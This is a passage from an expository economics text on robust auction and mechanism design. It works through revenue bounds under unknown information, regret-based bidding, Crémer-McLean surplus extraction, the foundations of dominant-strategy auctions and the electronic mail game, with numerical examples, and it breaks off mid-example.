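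The bidders need not know the distribution of values. Dekel and Wolinsky require only that each bidder thinks that she might have the highest value and that, if she does, more than a few rivals in a large auction probably have the same value. Both conditions hold if values are independent and each possible value has at least some fixed positive probability.

The finite list matters because its lowest bid ends the chain of ever lower bids. If bids can be any number, very low bids remain rationalizable no matter how many bidders there are. The argument also requires more bidders when the steps between bids are smaller. With steps of 0.01, it requires more than a hundred rivals who share the highest value, although Dekel and Wolinsky note that their proof assumes more bidders than necessary. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's wide range seems a better guide to an auction with a few bidders who bid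 in cents.

### Equilibrium with any information

If two bidders both bid 0.10 because each is sure of winning, at least one of them is wrong. An analyst can exclude such cases by assuming that bidders share a prior and play an equilibrium. But if she knows the distribution of values and not what else the bidders have learned, she would have to find the equilibria for every possible set of signals. Using Bayes correlated equilibrium, she can describe the outcomes of all these equilibria without specifying the signals.

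A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution μ of actions and payoff types that meets two conditions. It must give each profile of payoff types its known probability. It must also satisfy the obedience inequality

Σ μ(a_i, a_−i, θ) · [u_i(a_i, a_−i, θ) − u_i(a_i′, a_−i, θ)] ≥ 0

for every player i, payoff type θ_i, action a_i and alternative action a_i′. The sum runs over the others' actions and payoff types. If bidders don't know even their own values, it runs over those as well.

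A mediator could draw actions from μ and privately tell each player which one to take. The inequality means that a player who hears only her own instruction can do no better than obey it. The players' information might consist of such instructions, so every distribution that meets the conditions can arise in equilibrium.

Conversely, every equilibrium produces such a distribution, whatever signals the bidders see. Suppose several signals lead a bidder to bid 0.30. After each of them, 0.30 must be at least as good for her as 0.40, so it is also at least as good on average over all of them, as the inequality requires.

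*Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness* (Bergemann and Morris, 2017) shows that the prediction is this narrow because of the common prior. Without that prior, an analyst who allows for any further information can rule out only the actions removed by repeatedly deleting those that are never a best response, whatever probabilities a player assigns.

### How low revenue can fall

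Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, use this approach to find the lowest winning bids that any information could produce. In their main example, an item is worth the same to both bidders, and this common value is uniform between 0 and 1. The item is worth 0.5 on average, and the bidders' information determines how much of this the seller gets:

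| What the bidders know about the common value | Seller's revenue | Bidders' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the same | 0.500 | 0 |
| One knows it exactly, the other knows nothing more | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Each has an independent signal, and the higher signal equals the value | 0.167 | 0.333 |

If both bidders have the same information, competition raises the price to what they expect the item to be worth. If only one bidder is informed, she bids half the item's value, while the other bids a random amount between 0 and 0.5 and makes no profit on average.

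In the last row, a signal is at most s with probability √s, and each bidder bids a third of her signal. A bidder with a signal of 0.6 bids 0.20 and wins if her rival's signal is lower, which happens with probability 0.77. When she wins, she pays 0.20 for an item worth 0.6, so she earns 0.31 on average.

If she bid 0.30 instead, she would win more often and sometimes get an item worth more than 0.6, but she would also pay more. Her expected profit would still be 0.31. Every bid between 0.20 and 1/3 gives the same expected profit, so she has no reason to bid more.

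The proof that no other information could lower revenue further depends on this indifference. Very low winning bids cannot be an equilibrium, because a bidder could win much more often by bidding slightly more. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris consider a bidder who raises any bid below some amount b to b and leaves the rest unchanged. She then wins whenever the winning bid would have been below b.

This deviation is least attractive if the lowest winning bids occur when the item is worth least. In the worst case for the seller, the winning bid is therefore an increasing function β(v) of the value. Suppose that each bidder normally wins half the time, and let b = β(w). The deviation is unprofitable if

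∫₀ʷ (v − β(w)) dv ≤ ½ · ∫₀ʷ (v − β(v)) dv.

The left side is what the deviator earns by always winning when the value is below w, and the right side is what she would normally earn in those cases. Rearranging gives

β(w) ≥ w/4 + (1/(2w)) · ∫₀ʷ β(v) dv.

Since bids can't be negative, the winning bid is at least w/4. Putting w/4 into the integral raises the bound to 5w/16, repeating the step raises it to 21w/64, and the bounds converge to w/3. The average winning bid is therefore at least 1/6, which is exactly what the seller gets in the last row of the table.

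Bergemann and colleagues prove a similar bound for any distribution of values and any number of bidders. If the distribution treats the bidders symmetrically, some information structure attains the bound. For two bidders, it follows from their formula that the lowest possible revenue is

∫ (1 − √Q(x))² dx,

where Q(x) is the probability that the lower of the two values is at most x, and values start at 0. If the values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this equals 5/3 − π/2, or about 0.096. In the standard equilibrium, revenue is 0.333.

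Revenue can also be as high as 0.667, the average of the higher value. This happens when the bidders know roughly what the higher value is but not who has it, so they compete away all their profits.

Even the total benefit from the sale can vary. Suppose each bidder sees only the other's value and bids half of it. A winning bidder's own value equals her bid on average, so she expects no profit, but no other bid would do better. Revenue is still 1/3, but the item always goes to the bidder who values it less.

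These extremes rely on bidders not knowing their own values. Bidders who know their values can each secure some profit, so the seller can no longer get the full 0.667. Inefficiency is also limited, as Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos showed that with independent private values, the first-price auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the highest possible total value. The lowest possible revenue is harder to find when bidders know their values, and Bergemann and colleagues give a formula only for the case where each bidder has one of two values.

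The result is therefore a range for revenue rather than a predicted bid. The lower end of this range is positive because bidders who share a prior cannot all expect to win with very low bids. Assuming only that bidders are rational gives no positive lower bound. A second-price auction does not guarantee positive revenue either, since one bidder may always win and pay nothing.

An analyst can also use the bounds to infer the distribution of values from bids. Suppose she knows that the item has a common value, uniform between 0 and some unknown maximum, and that winning bids average 0.15 in auctions with two bidders. Revenue must be between a sixth and a half of the maximum, so the maximum is between 0.3 and 0.9. She would need to know more about the bidders' information to narrow this range.

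### A noisy signal about the rival

Information also affects revenue in less extreme, fairly ordinary cases. For example, a construction firm might notice that its rival is already busy and conclude that the rival's costs will be high. Fang and Morris (2006), in *Multidimensional private value auctions*, work out how such noisy signals affect revenue when there are two bidders and neither knows what signal the other has seen.

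In the simplest case, each bidder's value is either low or high, and each bidder sees a signal of her rival's value that is correct with probability q. In a second-price auction, the bidders ignore the signals and bid their values. In a first-price auction, a bidder with a high value bids less if her signal suggests that her rival's value is low.

Suppose the values are 0 and 1, with equal probability. When q = 0.75, a bidder with value 1 bids a random amount between 0 and 0.08 if the signal suggests a weak rival, and between 0.08 and 0.60 if it suggests a strong one. If the signals were useless, she would bid between 0 and 0.50. Fang and Morris's formula gives these revenues:

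| Accuracy q | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (useless) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.173 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 0.206 | 0.250 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A signal that is right three times out of four costs the first-price seller almost a third of her revenue, although the item still goes to a bidder who values it most. She loses revenue when both bidders have a high value but at least one of them thinks her rival is weak. This never happens with perfect signals, because two bidders with high values know they must compete.

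Other signals have the opposite effect, so the second-price auction is not always better for the seller. In another of Fang and Morris's examples, values are uniform between 0 and 1, and each bidder learns only whether her rival's value is above 0.5. A bidder whose value is above 0.5 and whose rival's value is below it must bid fairly aggressively to be likely to win. In a second-price auction she would win anyway and pay only her rival's value. First-price revenue rises to nearly 0.4, compared with 1/3 in the second-price auction.

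The bidders might both pay for this information even though it leaves them both worse off. If neither has it, each expects to earn 0.167 in the first-price auction. If only one has it, she expects to earn 0.179 and her rival 0.121. If both have it, each expects to earn 0.133. If the bidders can see each other's purchases and the information costs less than about 0.012, each gains by buying it whether or not the other does. In a second-price auction, neither would pay anything for it.

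With three possible values, the first-price auction can also give the item to a bidder who doesn't value it most, because a bidder with the middle value who expects a strong rival may outbid one with a high value who expects a weak rival. With two possible values, the auction usually has no equilibrium if one bidder's signal is more accurate than the other's. An analyst who knows the exact information structure may get a single prediction, but a slightly different structure can lead to a different prediction or none.

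### Bidders who prepare for the worst

All these bidders assign probabilities to what their rivals might do, but real bidders may be unable or unwilling to do this. Bernhard Kasberger and Karl Schlag surveyed auction consultants and found that many bidders in high-stakes auctions struggle to assign probabilities to their opponents' bids and values.

In 2006, Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed a model of such players, which they called a robust game. Players know each other's strategies but not a probability distribution over the uncertain payoffs. Each uses the maxmin criterion, choosing the strategy with the highest worst-case expected payoff over all the payoffs she considers possible. Every ex post equilibrium is also a robust-game equilibrium. Unlike ex post equilibria, robust-game equilibria always exist in finite games with bounded uncertainty about payoffs.

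Suppose everyone knows that bidder 1's value is 0.6, that bidder 2's is somewhere between 0 and 0.4, and that bidder 1 wins ties. In one equilibrium, bidder 2 bids his value and bidder 1 bids 0.40. Her bid guarantees her a profit of 0.20, whereas any lower bid might lose and earn nothing. If she thought his value was uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.4, she would bid 0.30 against the same strategy and expect to earn 0.225.

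The criterion determines her bid here only because she can be sure of winning at a profit. If bidder 2's value may be as high as 1 and he bids up to 1, she cannot guarantee a profit. Every bid from 0 to 0.60 then earns her nothing in the worst case, so the criterion does not distinguish among them.

### Minimising regret

A bidder who cares about regret compares her profit with what she could have earned had she known how her rivals bid. Let B be the distribution of her rivals' bids and U(b, B) her expected profit from bidding b. Her loss is

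(the highest U(b′, B) over all bids b′) − U(b, B),

and she chooses the bid whose largest loss over all the distributions she considers possible is smallest.

Suppose the bidder with value 0.6 has no idea what her rival will bid. If she bids b and he bids 0, she pays b more than necessary. If he bids just above b, she misses a profit of almost 0.6 − b. To minimize the larger of these two losses, she makes them equal by bidding 0.30. Her choice is the same if she also considers probability distributions over his bids, because her largest loss always occurs when his bid is certain.

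In 2004 Nathanaël Hyafil and Craig Boutilier used minimax regret to define an equilibrium for players who know each other's strategies but not the distribution of types. They did not study first-price auctions, but their definition is easy to apply to them. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and everybody bids half of their value. The highest rival bid could then be anything from 0 to 0.5, and each bidder minimizes her maximum regret by bidding half of her own value. This is therefore an equilibrium for any distribution of values between 0 and 1.

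The regret-minimising bid, half the bidder's value, matches the standard equilibrium for two bidders with uniform values only by coincidence. With ten bidders and uniform values, the standard equilibrium bid for a value of 0.6 is 0.54. The regret-minimising bidder still bids 0.30, because the range of possible highest rival bids is the same with nine rivals as with one. If all nine bid half their values, she wins only 1 percent of the time. The criterion gives a precise bid but ignores which cases are likely.

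### Knowing a few facts about bids

In *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty*, Kasberger (2022) gives regret-minimising bidders some information they could realistically have. A house buyer, for example, can look up average prices in the neighbourhood but usually can't see all past bids. In one version of the model, bidders know the lowest, highest and average bid of their rivals. In another, they know the average winning bid instead of the average bid.

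Each bidder minimises their largest possible loss over all bid distributions that fit these facts. In equilibrium the facts must be true, given how everybody bids. Bidders therefore know neither the distribution of values nor each other's strategies, which distinguishes the model from both ex post equilibrium and Hyafil and Boutilier's approach.

With two bidders and uniform values, one can work out an equilibrium of the version with the average bid. Bids range from 0 to about 0.55 and average about 0.30, and the bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.38. She has two main worries:

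- Her rival might bid 0 with probability 0.45 and 0.55 otherwise, which gives the right average. She would then win 45 percent of the time, but any bid just above 0 would have done so too. Her loss is 0.45 × 0.38, or about 0.17.
- He might bid slightly more than 0.38 with probability 0.79 and 0 otherwise. A slightly higher bid would then have won every time instead of 21 percent of the time. Her loss is 0.79 × 0.22, which is also about 0.17.

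Bidding more would increase the first loss, and bidding less would increase the second. The facts about bids reduce her largest possible loss from 0.30 to 0.17.

The model predicts one bid for each value once we know the three facts. These facts depend on the distribution of values, so the equilibrium isn't independent of the prior, but the bidders don't have to know that distribution. The prediction is precise because the model assumes that bidders minimise regret. Kasberger notes that the prediction would not be sharp if bidders with the same kind of information used the maxmin criterion.

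An analyst can also use the model to infer values from bids, because bidders with higher values bid more. Kasberger did this for Californian highway contracts, which go to the lowest bidder, by estimating firms' costs from some auctions and using them to predict bids in auctions with a different number of bidders. The regret-based models predicted bids at least as well as standard equilibrium. The version with the average winning bid predicted best when all the bidders were large corporations, and the version with the average bid predicted best when all were small firms.

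This is evidence that the model describes what bidders do, but it does not show that they bid well. Kasberger and Schlag had also used regret to develop bidding rules for a single bidder, without assuming that anyone else followed them. On average, these rules would have earned bidders more than their actual bids did. As Kasberger points out, rules that outperform real bidders are unlikely to explain how those bidders behave.

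## Designing an auction for the worst case over beliefs

A seller must choose her rules before she knows what the bidders believe, so she may want the rules that earn the most under the beliefs worst for her. How much this caution costs her depends on what she could earn if she knew their beliefs. In the 1980s, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that a seller who knows the bidders' beliefs can often take their entire profit.

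### What a seller can earn if she knows the beliefs

Suppose two bidders each value a painting at 1 or 2, with these probabilities:

| | Bidder 2's value is 1 | Bidder 2's value is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's value is 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Bidder 1's value is 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The painting is worth 5/3 on average to whoever values it more. A low bidder, whose value is 1, thinks his rival is low with probability 2/3, while a high bidder thinks so with probability only 1/3. A second-price auction earns the seller 4/3 on average. Low bidders make no profit, but a high bidder makes 1 whenever his rival is low, so he expects a profit of 1/3.

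The seller can take this profit with a bet that pays a bidder k if his rival reports a low value and costs him 2k if his rival reports a high one. The bet is worth (2/3)k − (1/3)2k = 0 to a low bidder and (1/3)k − (2/3)2k = −k to a high bidder who poses as low. If the seller attaches the bet to every low report and makes k large enough, no high bidder will pose as low, so she can charge high bidders their full value.

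*Auction Design with Heterogeneous Priors* (Pham and Yamashita, 2023) describes a simple version in which everyone who enters the second-price auction must also accept the bet, with k = 1/3. The bet depends only on the rival's report, so each bidder still does best to bid his value. Low bidders break even, and a high bidder's average loss of 1/3 on the bet cancels his profit in the auction, so the seller earns the whole surplus of 5/3.

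Crémer and McLean's method works for any finite list of values, provided that no type's belief is a weighted average of other types' beliefs. Even a slight correlation between values is enough, but the bets can then become very large. If the two values matched with probability 0.51 instead of 2/3, a bidder would have to accept a bet that pays 12 if his rival is low and costs about 12.5 if his rival is high, while the painting is worth at most 2. Bidders who dislike risk or have little money would refuse.

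The scheme also fails if the seller is wrong about the beliefs. Suppose a low bidder thinks his rival is equally likely to be low or high. The bet is then worth k/2 − (1/2)2k = −k/2 to him. Since he makes no profit in the auction, he stays away. If the sale requires both bidders to take part, high bidders stay away too, because they could only meet another high bidder, in which case they would make nothing in the auction and lose 2/3 on the bet. The seller then gets nothing instead of the expected 5/3.

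Zvika Neeman made a different criticism in *The Relevance of Private Information in Mechanism Design* (2004), which is that full extraction requires a bidder's beliefs to reveal the bidder's value. If a bidder with a low value and a bidder with a high value have the same beliefs, every bet is worth the same to both, so the seller cannot use bets to tell them apart.

This can happen without any change in the distribution of values. Suppose the art market is hot or cold with equal probability, and each bidder independently has a high value with probability 0.79 in a hot market and 0.21 in a cold one. These numbers reproduce the table above. If the bidders can see whether the market is hot or cold, they learn nothing more about their rivals from their own values. The seller can then earn at most about 1.56, even if she can see it too.

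### The case for dominant-strategy auctions

*Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Chung and Ely, 2007) considers a seller with one item and bidders who have private values and are free to stay away. The seller has an estimate of the distribution of values but knows nothing about the bidders' beliefs. She may use any rules, including ones that ask bidders what they believe about each other's values and beliefs. She judges each auction by its lowest expected revenue over all possible beliefs, assuming that the bidders play the equilibrium she likes best.

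Chung and Ely proved that, under a regularity condition on the distribution of values, no auction has a better guarantee than the best dominant-strategy auction. This does not follow from the earlier equivalence between ex post equilibrium and equilibrium under every belief, because that result concerns a designer who wants a particular outcome for each profile of values. This seller cares only about revenue and is willing to let the outcome vary with beliefs.

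In the example, the best dominant-strategy auction picks the winner by coin toss if the reports are equal, and the winner pays the value he reported. If the reports differ, the high bidder wins and pays 1.5. He makes 0.5, the same as he would make on average by reporting the low value, which would give him an even chance of winning at a price of 1. The seller earns 1.5 on average.

We can show that no auction guarantees more than 1.5 by finding one set of beliefs under which none earns more. Suppose low bidders think their rival is equally likely to be low or high, while high bidders have the correct beliefs. The seller could offer low bidders a bet that pays x if the rival is low and costs x if the rival is high, which they would consider fair. A high bidder who posed as low would expect to lose x/3 on the bet, so the seller could charge high bidders x/3 more. But the seller thinks a low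 bidder's rival is low with probability 2/3, so she expects to lose x/3 to each low bidder. Since low and high bidders are equally common, she gains nothing overall. Reversing the bet does not help.

The general proof uses the same idea. Let g be the seller's distribution of values. In the critical beliefs, a bidder with value v_i gives the others' values v_−i a probability proportional to

Σ g(w, v_−i),

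where the sum runs over all values w that are at least v_i. For a low bidder in the example, the sums are 1/3 + 1/6 and 1/6 + 1/3, which gives one half each.

If the seller lowers the price for one type of bidder, she must give all higher types the same reduction, because they would otherwise imitate him. A reduction that applies only when the others have values v_−i therefore costs her in proportion to the probability that the others have those values and the bidder has this type or a higher one. Under the critical beliefs, the bidder values the reduction in the same proportion, so the seller cannot gain by betting with him, that is, by giving him more money when his rivals have some values and less when they have others.

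The regularity condition concerns virtual values, which measure what the seller earns by selling to a bidder after allowing for the extra profit she must then leave to higher types. When possible values are a distance d apart, a bidder's virtual value is

v_i − d · (probability of v_−i together with a higher own value) / (probability of v_−i together with v_i).

A low bidder's virtual value is 1 − (1/6)/(1/3) = 0.5 if his rival is low, and 1 − (1/3)/(1/6) = −1 if his rival is high. A high bidder's virtual value is always 2. Regularity requires that once a bidder's virtual value reaches zero, it is positive at all his higher values, and that once it reaches a rival's, it is above the rival's at all his higher values. Under regularity, the seller only has to stop each bidder from imitating the next lower type.

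Li (2017), in *Essays on Mechanism Design*, calls a set of beliefs like the one in the example a Bayesian foundation for dominant-strategy auctions. Such a foundation implies the maxmin result because the dominant-strategy auction earns the same under all beliefs, and no other auction earns more under these particular beliefs.

### How strange are the critical beliefs?

By the seller's estimate, the low bidders in the example hold wrong beliefs. Chung and Ely show with a counterexample that a Bayesian foundation might not exist if the bidders' beliefs had to come from a common prior that agreed with her estimate. For instance, if bidders with the correct prior could see the art market's state, the seller could earn 1.56 rather than 1.5.

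Pham and Yamashita find that this exception is fragile. They call two distributions close if one can be turned into the other by moving values a short distance. Suppose a bidder's prior is a slightly shifted version of the seller's:

| Pair of values in the bidder's prior | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 − ε and 1 − ε | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 − ε | 1/6 |
| 2 − ε and 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/3 |

A bidder whose value is exactly 1 is now certain that his rival's value is 2 − ε, and a bidder whose value is 2 is certain that his rival's value is 2. Both expect to lose the seller's bet, so nobody takes part, however small ε is. Pham and Yamashita prove that if the seller thinks every bidder's prior is within some positive distance of hers, the most she can guarantee herself is again what the dominant-strategy auction guarantees. If she worries that her own estimate is slightly wrong too, she can keep nearly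 the same guarantee by lowering her prices a little.

This result depends heavily on the measure of distance, which allows a tiny difference in a bidder's own value to reveal a great deal about his rival. If the possible values stayed at 1 and 2 and only their probabilities changed slightly, each bidder's belief about his rival would also change only slightly, and the seller could still use bets.

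Zhang and Zhou extend Chung and Ely's result to a seller who knows only that each type's belief lies in a certain convex set. They show that, again under a regularity condition, she can do no better than an auction in which telling the truth is optimal under every belief in that set.

For example, suppose she knows that high bidders have the correct beliefs and that low bidders think their rival is low with a probability between 0.6 and 2/3. She can attach to each low report a bet that pays the bidder 0.25 if the rival is low and costs him 0.375 if the rival is high. Low bidders expect to at least break even. A high bidder who posed as low would expect to lose 1/6 on the bet, which cancels his gain from buying at a lower price, so the seller can charge high bidders their full value. She expects to lose a little to low bidders on the bets, but still earns 1.625. With a modest amount of knowledge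 about beliefs, she recovers three quarters of the difference between 1.5 and 5/3.

### Traders who may buy or sell

Chen and Li (2018), in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, ask how far Chung and Ely's result extends beyond auctions when values are private and payoffs are linear in money. Besides regularity, their main condition is that the most tempting lies form the same pattern whatever the others report and whichever outcomes the designer chooses. In a single-item auction, for example, each bidder is always most tempted to imitate the next lower type. The condition also holds for many public-good problems and for trade between two parties when it is known who is the buyer and who is the seller.

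It can fail when people don't know whether they will buy or sell. Suppose a trader values a share at 2 or 3 with equal probability. A broker will turn out to have either a spare share to sell to her or a customer who will pay 5 for hers. The trader wants to understate her value if she expects to buy and overstate it if she expects to sell. The broker's best dominant-strategy offer is to sell at 2 and buy at 3, which earns him 2 either way.

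Now suppose the broker asks her to name a single price, 2 or 3, at which she will trade in either direction. Whatever her value, she names 2 if she thinks she is more likely to buy and 3 if she thinks she is more likely to sell. The broker earns 2 if she guesses right and 3 if she guesses wrong.

In this simple case the broker's guarantee doesn't improve, because he gains nothing if the trader always guesses right. But Li describes a model with two traders, either of whom may turn out to be the buyer, in which a single mechanism earns strictly more than the best dominant-strategy one whatever the traders believe. Dominant-strategy mechanisms therefore have no maxmin justification in that model. Chen and Li's other example is an auction in which a bidder's payoff from not taking part depends on his type.

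### Side bets between bidders

Tilman Börgers makes a more basic objection in *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2017). He accepts that the dominant-strategy auction has the best guarantee, but points out that the seller can add side bets that never reduce her revenue and sometimes increase it.

Suppose that, of three bidders, bidder 1 is sure that bidder 3 has a high value, bidder 2 is sure that bidder 3 has a low value, and each knows that the other disagrees. The seller runs the usual dominant-strategy auction and also lets bidders 1 and 2 bet on bidder 3's report. The loser pays 1, the winner receives 0.9, and the seller keeps 0.1. Both are happy to bet because each is sure of winning. Bidder 3 has no stake in the bet, and the other two cannot influence it with their own reports, so truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy for all three. If nobody wants to bet,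 the seller earns the same as in the usual auction.

The seller should not bet against a bidder herself, because a bidder who is sure about his rival's value may have good reason to be. She can safely charge a fee for bets between bidders, because she earns the same whoever is right.

Börgers's objection seems right about the maxmin criterion, which ignores every improvement outside the worst case. Bidders who share a prior would refuse such bets, since each would take the other's willingness to bet as a sign that he knew something. A seller who expects them to refuse has little to gain from offering bets. But Chung and Ely's seller considers all beliefs possible, including those of bidders who knowingly disagree, so she can't really rule out gains from bets for this reason.

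In *Undominated Mechanisms*, Börgers, Li and Wang (2024) propose a different criterion. They reject a mechanism if some other mechanism does at least as well in every scenario the designer considers plausible and strictly better in at least one. This rules out auctions that the seller could improve with side bets, but can leave her many mechanisms to choose from.

### When bidders are unsure of the item's value

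So far, each bidder has known his own value. Bidders for an oil field or a company may have only partial information about its value, which is the same for all of them, and the seller may not know what information they have. In *Informationally Robust Optimal Auction Design*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017) study an auction with two bidders and an item worth either 0 or 1 to both. Everyone knows the probability of each value. The bidders share a prior but may have any further information.

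Bergemann and colleagues judge an auction by its lowest expected revenue over all the information bidders might have and all equilibria. When the item's two possible values are equally likely and average 0.5, the highest revenue an auction can guarantee is about 0.253. This guarantee assumes the worst equilibrium for the seller, whereas Chung and Ely's assumes the best one.

| Auction | Guaranteed revenue | Share of the best guarantee |
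|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0 | 0% |
| First-price | 0.086 | 34% |
| Posted price, chosen at random | 0.187 | 74% |
| An earlier auction by Songzi Du | 0.240 | 95% |
| The best auction | 0.253 | 100% |

The second-price auction guarantees the seller no revenue because one bidder may always win and pay nothing. Ruling out weakly dominated bids does little to prevent this when values are interdependent.

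In the auction with the best guarantee, each bidder asks for a share of the item between 0 and 1, which can also be a probability of getting it. The seller serves the bidders in random order until nothing is left. If two bidders ask for 0.7 and 0.6, the one who asked for 0.7 gets 0.7 when served first and 0.4 when served second, for an average of 0.55. The other gets 0.45 on average. The payment rule is more complicated and depends on the probability that the item is worth 1. A seller might reasonably prefer Du's auction, which has simpler payments and gives up only 5 percent of the guarantee. The first-price auction gives up much more, but she can run it without knowing any probabilities.

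### Why so many auctions do equally well in the worst case

The worst information for the seller takes a surprisingly simple form. Each bidder sees an independent signal s_i, uniform between 0 and 1. Given both signals, the item's expected value is

v(s₁, s₂) = min{ a / ((1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)), 1 },

where a is about 0.069. If both signals are 0.5, for example, the item is worth about 0.28 on average. With independent signals, the seller's revenue is the average virtual value of the bidder who gets the item, and bidder i's virtual value is now

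v − (1 − s_i) · (the rate at which v rises with s_i).

Wherever v is below 1, it rises at the rate v/(1 − s_i), so the virtual value is 0, and wherever v equals 1, it no longer rises, so the virtual value is 1. The seller therefore earns the same whichever bidder gets the item, and she neither gains nor loses by selling it when v is below 1. The most she can earn is the probability that v equals 1, about 0.253.

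One would expect this indifference in a worst case. If one auction did clearly better than all others under some information, it would probably have a smaller advantage and earn less under other information. The search for the worst case therefore tends to end at information under which many auctions do equally well.

Under this information, the seller could post a price of 0.253. Even a bidder with the lowest signal expects the item to be worth that much, so the item would always sell. But if the bidders knew what the item was worth, they would buy at this price only when it was worth 1, and the seller would earn 0.127. An auction that is optimal against the worst information may therefore have a poor guarantee. Bergemann and colleagues had to look for an auction that earns at least 0.253 under all other information too. They used Bayes correlated equilibrium, which let them search over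 all information and all equilibria in a single linear programme.

Assuming the best equilibrium instead of the worst would not raise the guarantee, because no equilibrium of any auction earns more than 0.253 under the worst information. But it would allow more auctions to achieve the best guarantee. With three or more bidders, for example, the seller could ask them to describe their information structure and then run the best auction for the description the majority gave. Honesty is an equilibrium because no single bidder can change the majority. However, the bidders could also agree on a false description, and the seller could then earn very little. Bergemann and colleagues' auction avoids this risk.

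The same kind of information limits the seller's guarantee less when there are more bidders. The limit is about 0.290 with three bidders and 0.378 with ten. Du had already constructed auctions whose guarantee approaches the item's full expected value as the number of bidders grows.

*Optimal Auction Design With Common Values* (Brooks and Du, 2021) solves the common-value problem for any number of bidders and any distribution of the value. The solution is a proportional auction, in which the sum of the bids determines how much of the item the seller sells and how much she collects in total. Each bidder's share of both is proportional to his bid, so if the bids are 3 and 1, the first bidder gets three quarters of what she sells and pays three quarters of the total. The guarantee again does not depend on which equilibrium the bidders play. In a 2024 article, Brooks and Du developed linear programmes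 that bound the best guarantee in other settings, including bilateral trade and public goods.

A seller who thinks the bidders could have any information is extremely cautious, as Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge. They think a reasonable model would lie somewhere between this and the usual assumption that she knows the bidders' information exactly.

### Choosing among auctions with the same guarantee

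Ties become even more common when the seller does not know the distribution of values. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, considers a seller who knows only the list of possible private values and uses only dominant-strategy auctions that nobody regrets entering. The worst case is that every bidder has the lowest possible value, so any auction that always earns at least that value has the best guarantee.

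With two bidders and values of 1 or 2, all of the following auctions guarantee 1:

| Auction | Revenue at (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sell to bidder 1 for 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Second-price auction, coin toss for ties | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C. Highest value wins, bidder 1 wins ties, highest possible prices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D. Highest value wins, coin toss for ties, highest possible prices | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

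Kambhampati breaks these ties by giving the seller an ordered list of beliefs. The seller first compares auctions under the first belief, which covers only worst cases. If some auctions tie, she compares those under the second belief, and so on.

If the list must eventually include every combination of values, the seller rejects weakly dominated auctions, including A and B. With only two possible values, every remaining auction gives the painting to a bidder who values it most and charges the highest prices compatible with honest bidding.

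With three possible values, this is no longer enough. If the values are 1, 2 and 3, the seller could treat a bidder with value 2 like one with value 1. When the other bidder's value is 1, this lowers her revenue at (2, 1) from 1.5 to 1 but raises it at (3, 1) from 1.5 to 2. The change would benefit a seller who considered (3, 1) before (2, 1), but that order does not suit a cautious seller, because (3, 1) is the more favourable case.

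Kambhampati's strictest criterion therefore requires the seller to consider combinations in order of revenue, starting with the lowest. Every auction that meets it is efficient, however many values there are. It also eliminates auction C, which earns 1 at (2, 1) and 2 at (1, 2). A seller using C would have to consider (2, 1) first, and she could raise her revenue there to 2 by letting bidder 2 win ties. Only D remains, though she may break ties between bidders with the highest possible value in any way. As the gaps between possible values shrink, D turns into an ordinary second-price auction with no reserve price above the lowest value.

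This is an unusual argument for efficient auctions, since a seller who knows the distribution of values generally does better with a reserve price. The argument works because her revenue tends to rise with the bidders' values, so a cautious seller will not give up sales to low bidders to earn more from high ones. However, the criterion compares only dominant-strategy auctions, so it does not help a seller considering side bets or facing bidders with unknown information about a common value.

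The same criterion can lead to very inefficient outcomes when revenue does not rise with values. Suppose a firm can build a park for 1.5, and three residents each value it at 0 or 1. If all three value it at 1 and the firm always builds when this is efficient, no single resident's report affects the decision, so the firm cannot charge anyone and loses 1.5. Kambhampati's criterion selects a rule that always builds the park when all three want it, but builds it with probability only 3/7 when two do, even though they value it at 2 in total. The firm makes a profit of about 0.21 in both cases. As the number of residents grows and the cost per person stays the same, the probability of building the park falls towards zero unless nearly everyone wants it.

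## Small changes in beliefs and the fragility of unique equilibria

An analyst who trusts her model may need an equilibrium to hold only under beliefs close to the ones she assumed, not under all beliefs. Even this weaker requirement can fail, because a small change in beliefs can remove an equilibrium. If one small change leaves only one equilibrium, a different small change may leave another equilibrium instead.

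### The electronic mail game

The best-known example comes from Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, and is related to an old puzzle about two allied generals who must coordinate an attack. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, use a version with these payoffs for each general, where θ measures how favourable the conditions are:

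| | The other attacks | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | θ | θ − 1 |
| Do not attack | 0 | 0 |

A general who thinks the other will attack with probability q expects a payoff of θ − 1 + q from attacking. If θ = 0.4, she should attack only if q is at least 0.6. When it is common knowledge that θ = 0.4, both attacking is an equilibrium, which gives each general 0.4, and so is neither attacking, which gives each 0.

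Now suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only general 1 knows which. If it is 0.4, her computer sends general 2 a message. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives, but any message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The generals see how many messages their own computers sent and received, and then decide.

- If general 1 knows that θ is −0.4, she loses by attacking whatever general 2 does, so she stays put.
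- If general 2 has received nothing, he is 99 percent sure that θ is −0.4, so he stays put too.
- Suppose general 1 knows that θ is 0.4 but has had no answer. Either her message got lost, with probability 0.01, or the answer did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. She therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that general 2 has received nothing and will stay put. Attacking would give her at most 0.4 − 1 + 0.4975, or about −0.10.
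- Suppose general 2 has received one message but no reply to his answer. By the same calculation, he thinks it slightly more likely than not that his answer got lost. General 1 is then in the position just described, so he stays put.

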